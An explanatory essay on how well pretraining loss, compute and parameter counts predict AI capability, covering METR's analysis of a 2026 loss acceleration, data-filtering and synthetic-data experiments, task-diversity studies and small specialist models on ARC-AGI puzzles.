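The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken six and a half years at the first rate and eleven months at the second. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10.

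The index did not bend at about the same time, and neither did METR's own capability index, MCI, which suggests that loss is not a reliable guide to broad ability. Two years earlier, the best score on Epoch AI's index had begun to rise nearly twice as fast, but OpenAI's loss hardly moved. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

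On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models differ not only in loss but also in how effectively they use many output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly constant. Both indices let a model write without a length limit before it answers, so both reward this skill.

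Invented numbers show how this could hide the bend. Suppose the index rises by 16 points a year. Before 2026, lower loss contributes 2 points and better use of output tokens contributes 14. In 2026 the loss falls seven times as fast and contributes 14 points. If better use of output tokens contributes only 2 that year, the index still rises by 16 points and its trend doesn't bend.

The explanation works only if the second kind of progress slowed just as the first sped up. That is possible if OpenAI shifted its effort back to pretraining, but METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports. A simpler possibility is that the index is too imprecise to show a recent change. Epoch AI's intervals for the newest models span several points, and there is less than a year of data after a bend in February.

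The bend may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. If gw is right, extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake. That line would take OpenAI from its internal model's 0.732 to Pachocki's 0.70 in about two and a half months.

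Anthropic's loss did not stall for as long. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by about 0.043 a year, reaching 0.225 for an internal model in November. METR concludes that the decline sped up at Anthropic in 2026 too, though less than at OpenAI, and warns against comparing the two series directly because they are based on different text.

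### How reliable the loss figures are

OpenAI's test text is private, so outsiders can't measure other models on it or check it for faults. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, had already objected to reporting loss on a single undivided body of text, because such text mixes several kinds of language and a model's loss on one kind doesn't necessarily predict its loss on the others. They built a benchmark that measures loss on each kind separately.

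The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related doubt about OpenAI's figures. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code might exaggerate their progress. If so, the loss could have fallen quickly in 2026 without a matching gain in general ability, which would also explain why the index did not bend. Ivanov's results count against this. He measured loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and his estimate hardly changed from one to another. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, although losses on the individual datasets within them were not always as strongly correlated. But his models were open-weight, and OpenAI's may have shifted further towards code.

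Loss per token is also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second uses 240 longer tokens, its loss per token is about 0.94. That difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the tokenizers, and it is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published curve corrects for this. If the new tokenizer uses fewer tokens for code, an uncorrected curve would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and exaggerate how flat the curve is after GPT-4.

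Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. Comparing models trained on different data is harder. For this reason, Patel and Han used benchmark scores instead of loss when they compared datasets from different years, although the scores were noisier.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks this unlikely. If the error on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens were independent, the uncertainty in the average would be 0.015 for a sample of 10,000 tokens and 0.0015 for a million. Some of this uncertainty cancels when comparing models tested on the same text. The fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be chance with either sample size, but the difference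 of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 may be due to chance.

A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to raise it on purpose, and Kaplan lists several ways to do this that would reduce ability only slightly after reinforcement learning. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or use a different method such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once. They could also leave the test text in a format that was not in the training data. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as any other model.

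Customers don't choose a model for its low pretraining loss, so a developer could raise the loss with almost no harm to its business. Lowering a score on a capabilities index would be harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan also expects that companies would respond to a limit on loss by training smaller base models and using much more reinforcement learning. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Loss would then predict capability less well than it did when the companies published their curves.

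### From average ability to particular tasks

Even for base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, a lower loss does not guarantee a better result on any particular question. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why this happens in multiple-choice tests, using twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

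On such a test, a base model usually gives each listed answer a probability, and the marker counts the most probable one as its choice. The probability of the correct answer behaves much like loss and improves steadily with scale. The mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which may not change as steadily. The table shows an invented question with one wrong option.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
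|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct answer's share of the two | 67% | 44% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because the wrong answer's probability increased more. Both models assign the remaining probability to words that aren't among the options.

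Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 per cent of questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 per cent. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability, did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the wrong answers. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

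They also cite a study by Gadre and colleagues, who found that individual tasks are hard to predict but that averages over dozens of varied benchmarks follow much clearer trends. Averaging largely cancels random errors on single questions. If each question's result had an independent random error of 0.4, the average of a thousand questions would have an error of only about 0.013. Averaging also reduces the noise in an index built from many benchmarks, which is part of why loss can track it so closely.

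OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures pair each loss with one index score, so they test how well loss predicts average capability, not how many tasks a model passes. Loss may predict performance better on some kinds of task than on others. GPT-4.5, for instance, was larger than GPT-4o, and larger models tend to recall more facts, so it may well have beaten o3 on obscure factual questions while scoring lower on average.

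Reinforcement learning probably makes models' capability profiles more uneven. Epoch AI checked whether four measures of capability improved faster around the arrival of reasoning models. Three did, but the measure built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, kept improving at the same rate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. A forecaster who knew a new reasoning model's loss and release date could therefore estimate its capability index fairly well but still misjudge its improvement on WeirdML.

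## Same size, different data: experiments that change only what a model reads

Pretraining loss is an average, so two models can reach the same loss by being good at different things. Some researchers have trained models of the same size, with the same or nearly the same compute, and changed only the data. Their results show how much the data affects what a model is good at.

### Loss on one kind of text against loss on another

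Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on tasks. They saved copies of each model throughout its training. For every copy they plotted the loss on held-out web text along one axis and the loss on a set of test questions along the other, counting only the error on the correct answer. As training continues, both losses fall and the points trace a curve, which they fitted with the formula:

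task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach on the text and on the questions, respectively. K and κ are constants fitted to the points. For two models on the same curve, a given improvement in text loss comes with the same improvement on the questions. A change in training that moves a model to another curve changes the size of the improvement on the questions that comes with a given improvement in text loss.

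Across more than 6,000 saved copies, most changes barely moved the curve, including changes to the model's size, the length of the passages it read and the optimiser's settings. Replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which processes text by a very different mechanism, also had little effect. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way, and even deleting duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly.

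The table shows losses for three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for their educational value, C4 is a general web collection, and The Pile mixes many sources, here without the copyrighted ones. PIQA, like HellaSwag, tests common sense.

| Pretraining data | Average loss on five kinds of text | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
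|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.26 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 5.63 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average loss on text, but on MMLU's exam questions the FineWeb-Edu model typically assigned the correct answer about 22 times the probability that the C4 model did. The C4 model was slightly better on both common-sense tests. The model trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on text but was not the best on any of the four tests. Swapping the Llama architecture for Mamba changed the MMLU loss by only 0.1 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.3 for C4.

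These models are tiny, and a Mamba model of similar size never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, so most of these differences would not yet affect how many tasks the models pass. The results also seem at odds with Ivanov's finding that loss and release date were enough to predict open-weight models' scores on the capabilities index. The most likely explanation is that commercial developers train on broadly similar mixtures of web text and code, so their models lie on similar curves. Models trained on an unusual mixture could fall outside this pattern.

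### A model with one subject missing

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 3 × 10²² operations per model. One model trained on all the text. For the others, they removed documents on a narrow area of biology with possible harmful uses and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and two of the filtered ones. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

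| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Filtered subject, each answer judged separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either test of the filtered subject, so the filtered models had learned essentially nothing that the second test measures. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents and lowered no other score by more than 1.7 points. The largest of these drops was on MMLU, which includes some biology. With a pass mark of 40 per cent, the unfiltered model passes the multiple-choice test of the filtered subject and all four general tests, while the filtered models pass only the general ones. Parameter count and training compute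 do not predict this difference.

The effect of filtering training data grows with scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a page about something else may contain a few medical sentences. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

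Rathi and Radford also estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model with token filtering, it was less than a 7,000th of the compute actually used. Filtering whole documents instead gave about a 30th, and both gaps were smaller for smaller models. The total training compute of the largest token-filtered model would therefore be a roughly accurate guide to its performance on most subjects, but would be off by a factor of more than 7,000 for medicine.

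### The Phi models and data written for teaching

Microsoft's Phi models are an attempt to improve small models by choosing and writing their training data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described the first, phi-1, which had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote short Python programs. They argued that public code is poor training data because much of it is boilerplate or makes no sense outside its own project.

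GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, and a simple classifier trained on those ratings cut 35 billion tokens of public code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises. A language model asked repeatedly for a textbook tends to produce the same one, so the prompts varied the topic, the intended reader and the names of the functions in the exercises.

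Their cleanest comparison used models with 350 million parameters, tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12 per cent after about 200 billion tokens. A model trained on filtered code for little more than a third as long scored 18 per cent, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20. After further training on the exercises, a model of that size scored 45 per cent.

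phi-1 itself scored 51 per cent, against 34 for StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for pretraining compute, StarCoder had used roughly 230 times as many operations. But phi-1 had read almost nothing except Python and text about it, so this result is about depth in one skill. Microsoft then applied the approach to general language. The report on phi-1.5, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), tentatively credits the exercises in its synthetic textbooks for the model's ability to answer questions without any post-training. Its successor Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 56.7 on MMLU, as *Small but Significant* (2025) recounts, while Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion scored 54.8.

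Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives its mixture as 40 per cent synthetic text, 15 per cent rewritten web pages, 15 per cent filtered web pages, 20 per cent code, and 10 per cent books, papers and similar sources. Microsoft generated the synthetic text from passages and questions that people had written. A model answered each question several times, and the team dropped the question if all the answers agreed, which meant it was too easy, or if none agreed. For programming, a model read existing code and wrote the instruction that might have led to it.

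Abdin and colleagues think such text is easier to learn from because each token follows from the ones before it. A person's written solution to a mathematics problem may start with the answer, which a model reading left to right would have to guess before seeing the working.

The table compares Phi-4 with a model of the same size and two larger ones, including GPT-4o, which generated some of Phi-4's training data. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, DROP tests reading comprehension, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

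| Test | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 78.7 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| DROP | 75.5 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA's science questions and on mathematics, but answered almost none of the factual questions. This may be partly because its post-training included examples meant to discourage invented answers. Whether Phi-4 is broader than Qwen 2.5 depends on the pass mark. At 50 per cent, Phi-4 passes five of the six tests and Qwen passes four. At 70 per cent, Phi-4 passes three and Qwen passes four.

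The weak recall comes from the data as well as the model's size. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with Phi-3-medium, an earlier 14-billion-parameter model that was also trained on web pages. The new model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 5 points higher on MATH, but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 8 points. Synthetic text teaches methods well, but it evidently repeats too few facts to use all of a model's capacity to store them.

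Microsoft also trained models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, changing only how it divided three quarters of the tokens among synthetic text, web pages and rewritten web pages. The model that got only synthetic text for that share averaged 0.8 points higher over eight tests than the one that got a split of synthetic text and web pages, but it scored 10 points lower on TriviaQA. To keep the model balanced, Microsoft chose a mixture that gave it slightly weaker reasoning and more knowledge.

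The later Phi models are less useful as evidence about pretraining data. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Its scores therefore also reflect what it learned from a stronger model.

### Suspicions of leaked test questions

These small models scored so high that some researchers suspected the test questions had leaked into the training data. Synthetic data makes leaks harder to rule out, because the model that writes the exercises may have read the public tests and can repeat a question in different words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found several reworded test questions in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by a GPT model, and noted that phi-1's developers, Gunasekar and colleagues, had detected subtle cases in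 their own data. The developers said that they had removed exercises resembling HumanEval problems and had checked phi-1 in other ways.

For Phi-4, Microsoft improved the cleaning and added a test that could not have leaked into the training data. It used the November 2024 editions of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American school mathematics contests, which appeared after all the training data had been collected. Abdin and colleagues ran the finished model on them, and it scored higher on average than much larger models. They also gave weight to tests such as GPQA, whose questions do not appear on the web.

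The contest result is strong evidence that Phi-4's mathematical ability is real. It cannot confirm the model's score on MMLU, which takes some of its questions from public websites, or the scores of earlier Phi models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked other synthetic data for ten-word sequences that also appeared in test questions, and found them in at most 0.057 per cent of documents. This suggests that rewriting web pages does not in itself copy many test questions, but a search for identical wording would miss any that a model had paraphrased.

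Even if no test questions had leaked into its training data, Phi-4 would do well on a narrower range of tasks than its best scores suggest. Microsoft wrote the data to improve performance on reasoning and academic questions, and the model excels on tests of both.

### Memorising tasks or learning a method

Data can also determine whether a model handles kinds of task it never saw in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers.

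Raventós and colleagues trained each network on 128 million sequences drawn from a fixed pool of M tasks. They varied M and kept the network and the total amount of data the same. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs x and an output y, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by w plus random noise. It had to infer the rule from these examples to predict the next output.

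There are two good ways to solve such problems. A memoriser knows the M rules in the pool, checks which ones fit the examples and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit better. This is the best possible strategy for tasks from the pool. A general method called ridge regression ignores the pool and calculates the rule from the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Suppose each input is a single number and the pool contains two rules, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by −1". A new task multiplies by 1.5, and the examples are 1 → 1.5 and 2 → 3. For an input of 3, the memoriser uses the closest rule in the pool and predicts 6. With the noise that Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression predicts about 4.3, close to the correct 4.5.

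With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the networks behaved like memorisers and failed on new tasks. As the pool grew, their answers moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by giving each network more sequences per task. With fewer tasks than that, the extra data made the network better at memorising and worse at new tasks. With more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression on every task, including new ones. For a smaller network the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

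Low loss on the training tasks did not mean that a network could do other tasks. A network trained on few tasks had a low loss on fresh examples of those tasks but failed on others. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold were somewhat less accurate on the training tasks but succeeded generally. Greater size did not help networks generalise either, and up to a point, larger networks needed more training tasks before they stopped memorising.

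The threshold is moderate compared with the number of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible rules grew exponentially. If language works the same way, a model could learn general methods from a training set that covers only a small part of what people might ask.

Later work has found the same shift in other settings, still in small networks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it across several kinds of problem, including one about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that its small network should never start to memorise when trained on more than about 7,000 tasks. A theoretical analysis, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), found that a more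 varied pool of training tasks narrows the gap in performance between those tasks and new ones. For one kind of learner, the more varied pool also lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

### The variety of reinforcement-learning environments

The closest test in real language models comes from post-training. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments for reinforcement learning. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku grid, and checks the answers. When a model answers 90 per cent of the hardest current problems correctly, the program starts generating harder ones.

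Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing. They trained each of four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others under otherwise identical conditions. Each increase in the number of training environments raised all four models' accuracy on the test environments. The amount of data cannot explain this, since even one environment can produce an unlimited supply of problems. The researchers report a steady improvement, with no threshold like the one in the regression experiments.

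The unseen environments came from the same hand-built collection as the training ones, so they tested fairly similar skills. Six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic give better evidence of breadth. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on the outside tests by 3.4 points. Continuing with the original problems raised it by 0.5 points and took more than three times as much compute. Some of the gain from the environments may come from their adjustable difficulty rather than their variety.

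In another comparison, two copies of the same starting model trained for the same number of steps, one on the 400 environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The copy trained on the environments did better on programming and logic, as one would expect, and also on two of the three mathematics tests. The two copies were about equal on the third.

Developers of AI agents now face the same choice between more tasks and more kinds of task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an agent trained in environments that are too alike may learn their surface patterns instead of skills it can use elsewhere. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes training on 7.4 per cent of the simulated business tasks that its system generated. Those tasks covered more than half of the 4,326 environments, so a developer can cut the number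 of tasks sharply while keeping much of the variety.

### Putting a number on diversity

Raventós and colleagues knew M, the number of tasks in the training data, before they trained a network. By comparing M with the threshold, they could predict almost perfectly whether the network would handle new tasks, so a fixed property of the data predicted one kind of breadth. But they knew M only because they had built the tasks themselves. They point out that it is unclear how to sort a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them.

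Researchers have proposed several substitutes, which *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) groups into three types. Some measure the distances between documents, usually after a model has turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Others sort the documents into clusters and record how many clusters there are and how evenly the documents are spread among them. The rest use a language model's judgments, for example by having ChatGPT attach detailed tags to each instruction in a training set.

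One well-known measure is the Vendi score, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) cites among many others. It compares every document with every other and converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct documents. Four documents with nothing in common score 4, four identical ones score 1, and two unrelated pairs of identical ones score 2. A developer can calculate the score on a sample before training. The result depends on the embedding, because one embedding may place two proofs close together and another may place them far apart.

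There is little evidence that any of these scores predicts breadth, and the experiments above give reasons to doubt that one number could. If a collection covered 100 equally common and completely different topics, removing one would lower its Vendi score only from 100 to 99, yet a model trained on the rest might do no better than guess on the missing topic. A diversity score also doesn't measure which tasks the data covers. Phi-4's synthetic text came in 50 broad types, which is varied by most standards, but the model still had little general knowledge.

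Experiments with small networks suggest that a useful measure of training data would need to include at least the number of tasks and how widely they are spread. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 networks trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, which were either close together or widely spread. Networks trained on similar tasks did poorly outside the range they had seen. Whether a network succeeded depended on both the number of tasks and their spread, so neither alone was enough to predict the outcome.

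The amount of training also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that the most varied data gave the best results only when training was long enough, and that moderately varied data was best for short runs. So the same diversity score could predict success at one training length and failure at another.

A more promising approach is to train a small model on the data and test it on tasks. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, the curve linking text loss to task loss did not change with model size, so a developer could find the curve for a new dataset with small models and expect larger ones to follow it. Microsoft similarly used models with 7 billion parameters to choose the data mixture for Phi-4, because mixtures ranked in much the same order at 7 billion parameters as at 14 billion, provided they differed enough. Both methods give a forecast before the large training run begins,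 but they measure a smaller model's behaviour on tasks rather than a static property of the data.

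## Small specialists: a 7-million-parameter puzzle solver and an 8-billion-parameter theorem prover

Training data can concentrate a model's ability on a few kinds of task, as it did in Microsoft's Phi models. Training a model for a single kind of task can concentrate its ability much further. In 2025, a network with 7 million parameters beat several well-known language models on a set of abstract puzzles, and a model with 8 billion parameters proved more theorems than one with 671 billion. Both are specialist models, trained or tuned for one narrow kind of task, and they are the hardest cases for inferring ability from size.

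### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle has two or three worked examples, each pairing an input grid of coloured cells with an output grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to one or two new inputs. In a simple puzzle, every input might contain a blue shape and every output the same shape, mirrored and coloured red. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. A solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

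*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) sorts the puzzles by the reasoning they need, such as recognising objects, rotating and reflecting them, counting, and completing patterns. The hardest puzzles require several rules in sequence. Because each puzzle has its own rule, Chollet's test is supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly contest, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The foundation keeps some puzzles hidden to check whether a system does as well on puzzles nobody could have trained on.

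### A network that revises its own answer

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only two layers. It keeps in memory the question, its current answer and a scratchpad of intermediate results that doesn't correspond to any particular answer.

The network first updates the scratchpad six times, each time using the question, the current answer and the previous scratchpad. Then it uses the scratchpad to update the answer. Three of these cycles make one improvement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. That makes up to 336 passes through the same two layers, or 672 layers in total, although the network stores weights for only two.

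Training compares the network's answer with the correct one after every improvement step and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network therefore learns to improve its current answer, even a wrong one. A language model that writes its answer one token at a time has no built-in way to go back and fix an early mistake.

The network did worse with four layers than with two. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the four-layer version solved 79.5 per cent and the two-layer version 87.4 per cent, with about the same amount of computation. Only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles were available for training, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised them. Larger networks usually do better, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they trained on far larger bodies of text.

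### Training on the puzzles it has to solve

TRM starts with random weights and trains on no ordinary text. For ARC-AGI-1, its training data came from the 800 public puzzles and 160 similar ones from a collection called ConceptARC. To enlarge this small set, Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or reflecting the grids, and shifting their contents. For Sudoku, the copies were reshuffled grids that still obeyed the rules.

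The network's training data includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers it has to give. A language model gets the same examples in its prompt, and its weights don't change.

Each copy of each puzzle has its own identifier, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. For a test question, the network receives the input grid and the identifier but not the worked examples, so any information it has about the puzzle's rule must be in its weights or in the identifier. It answers all the altered copies of the question, the alterations are undone, and the most common grid becomes the final answer. If 300 of 1,000 copies give the correct grid and no wrong grid appears more than 50 times, the final answer is correct even though most individual answers are wrong.

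TRM's published count of 7 million parameters evidently leaves out the identifiers. If 960 puzzles have about 1,000 copies each, the identifiers contain roughly 490 million adjustable numbers, some 70 times as many as the network itself. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, is nearly 100,000 times as large as TRM without the identifiers and about 1,400 times as large with them. Even parameter count therefore depends on what one includes. The Sudoku and maze networks don't have this problem, because each uses a single identifier for all its puzzles.

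### Scores beside those of language models

The table gives the percentages that Jolicoeur-Martineau reported in October 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is TRM's predecessor. The 27-million-parameter network in the row below it answers without revising.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
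| Network that answers once | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | undisclosed | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini | undisclosed | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | over 1 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 with custom software | over 1 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |

TRM beat four of the five language models, but Grok 4 was already well ahead of it on both tests. TRM solved only 7.8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

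TRM's best results were 87.4 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme and 85.3 per cent on a set of large mazes, while DeepSeek R1 scored zero on both. R1 had no special training on either task, whereas TRM had trained on 1,000 examples of the same kind of puzzle. The comparison therefore shows the effect of training on a task as well as what a small network can do.

### Which ingredients matter

Sapient, a Singapore laboratory, released HRM in June 2025. HRM had a slow "planner" network and a fast "worker" network, and Sapient credited its success to this hierarchy, which it compared to the brain's. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation. Sapient had reported 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize first ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the drop on ARC-AGI-1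 larger than usual, but it would have expected a score of about 10 per cent or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public set.

The foundation then changed HRM's parts one at a time:

- When it replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. The hierarchy therefore contributed little.
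- Letting the network revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and the score doubled between one pass and eight. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes, but allowed only one when tested, still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points.
- When it trained HRM only on the worked examples of the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles, the score fell from 41 to 31 per cent. Three quarters of the performance therefore came without the 560 extra puzzles, although the network could still learn things from one test puzzle that helped it with another.
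- Some altered copies were essential, but 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

The third result matters most for breadth. ARC Prize concluded that HRM stores in its weights something like a small program for each test puzzle, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not in its training. Unlike a person who has solved 400 puzzles, HRM would need more training before it could try another.

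On ARC, TRM has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) studied the trained copy that ARC Prize had used for verification. It solved 40 per cent of the 400 public test puzzles. When they gave it a blank or random identifier instead of the correct one, it solved none, although the grids and the network were the same. They suggest that the identifier retrieves a stored program, which the network interprets, but they did not look inside the network to confirm this.

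They also found that voting added almost 11 points to the network's score, which was only 29.25 per cent when it answered each puzzle once. ARC Prize had found that voting mattered little for HRM, but it had reduced the number of votes rather than removing voting, and a few dozen votes may be enough to get most of the gain. The repeated cycles added little. The network scored 38.25 per cent after the first cycle and never got above 40.5. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that revision is mainly useful in training.

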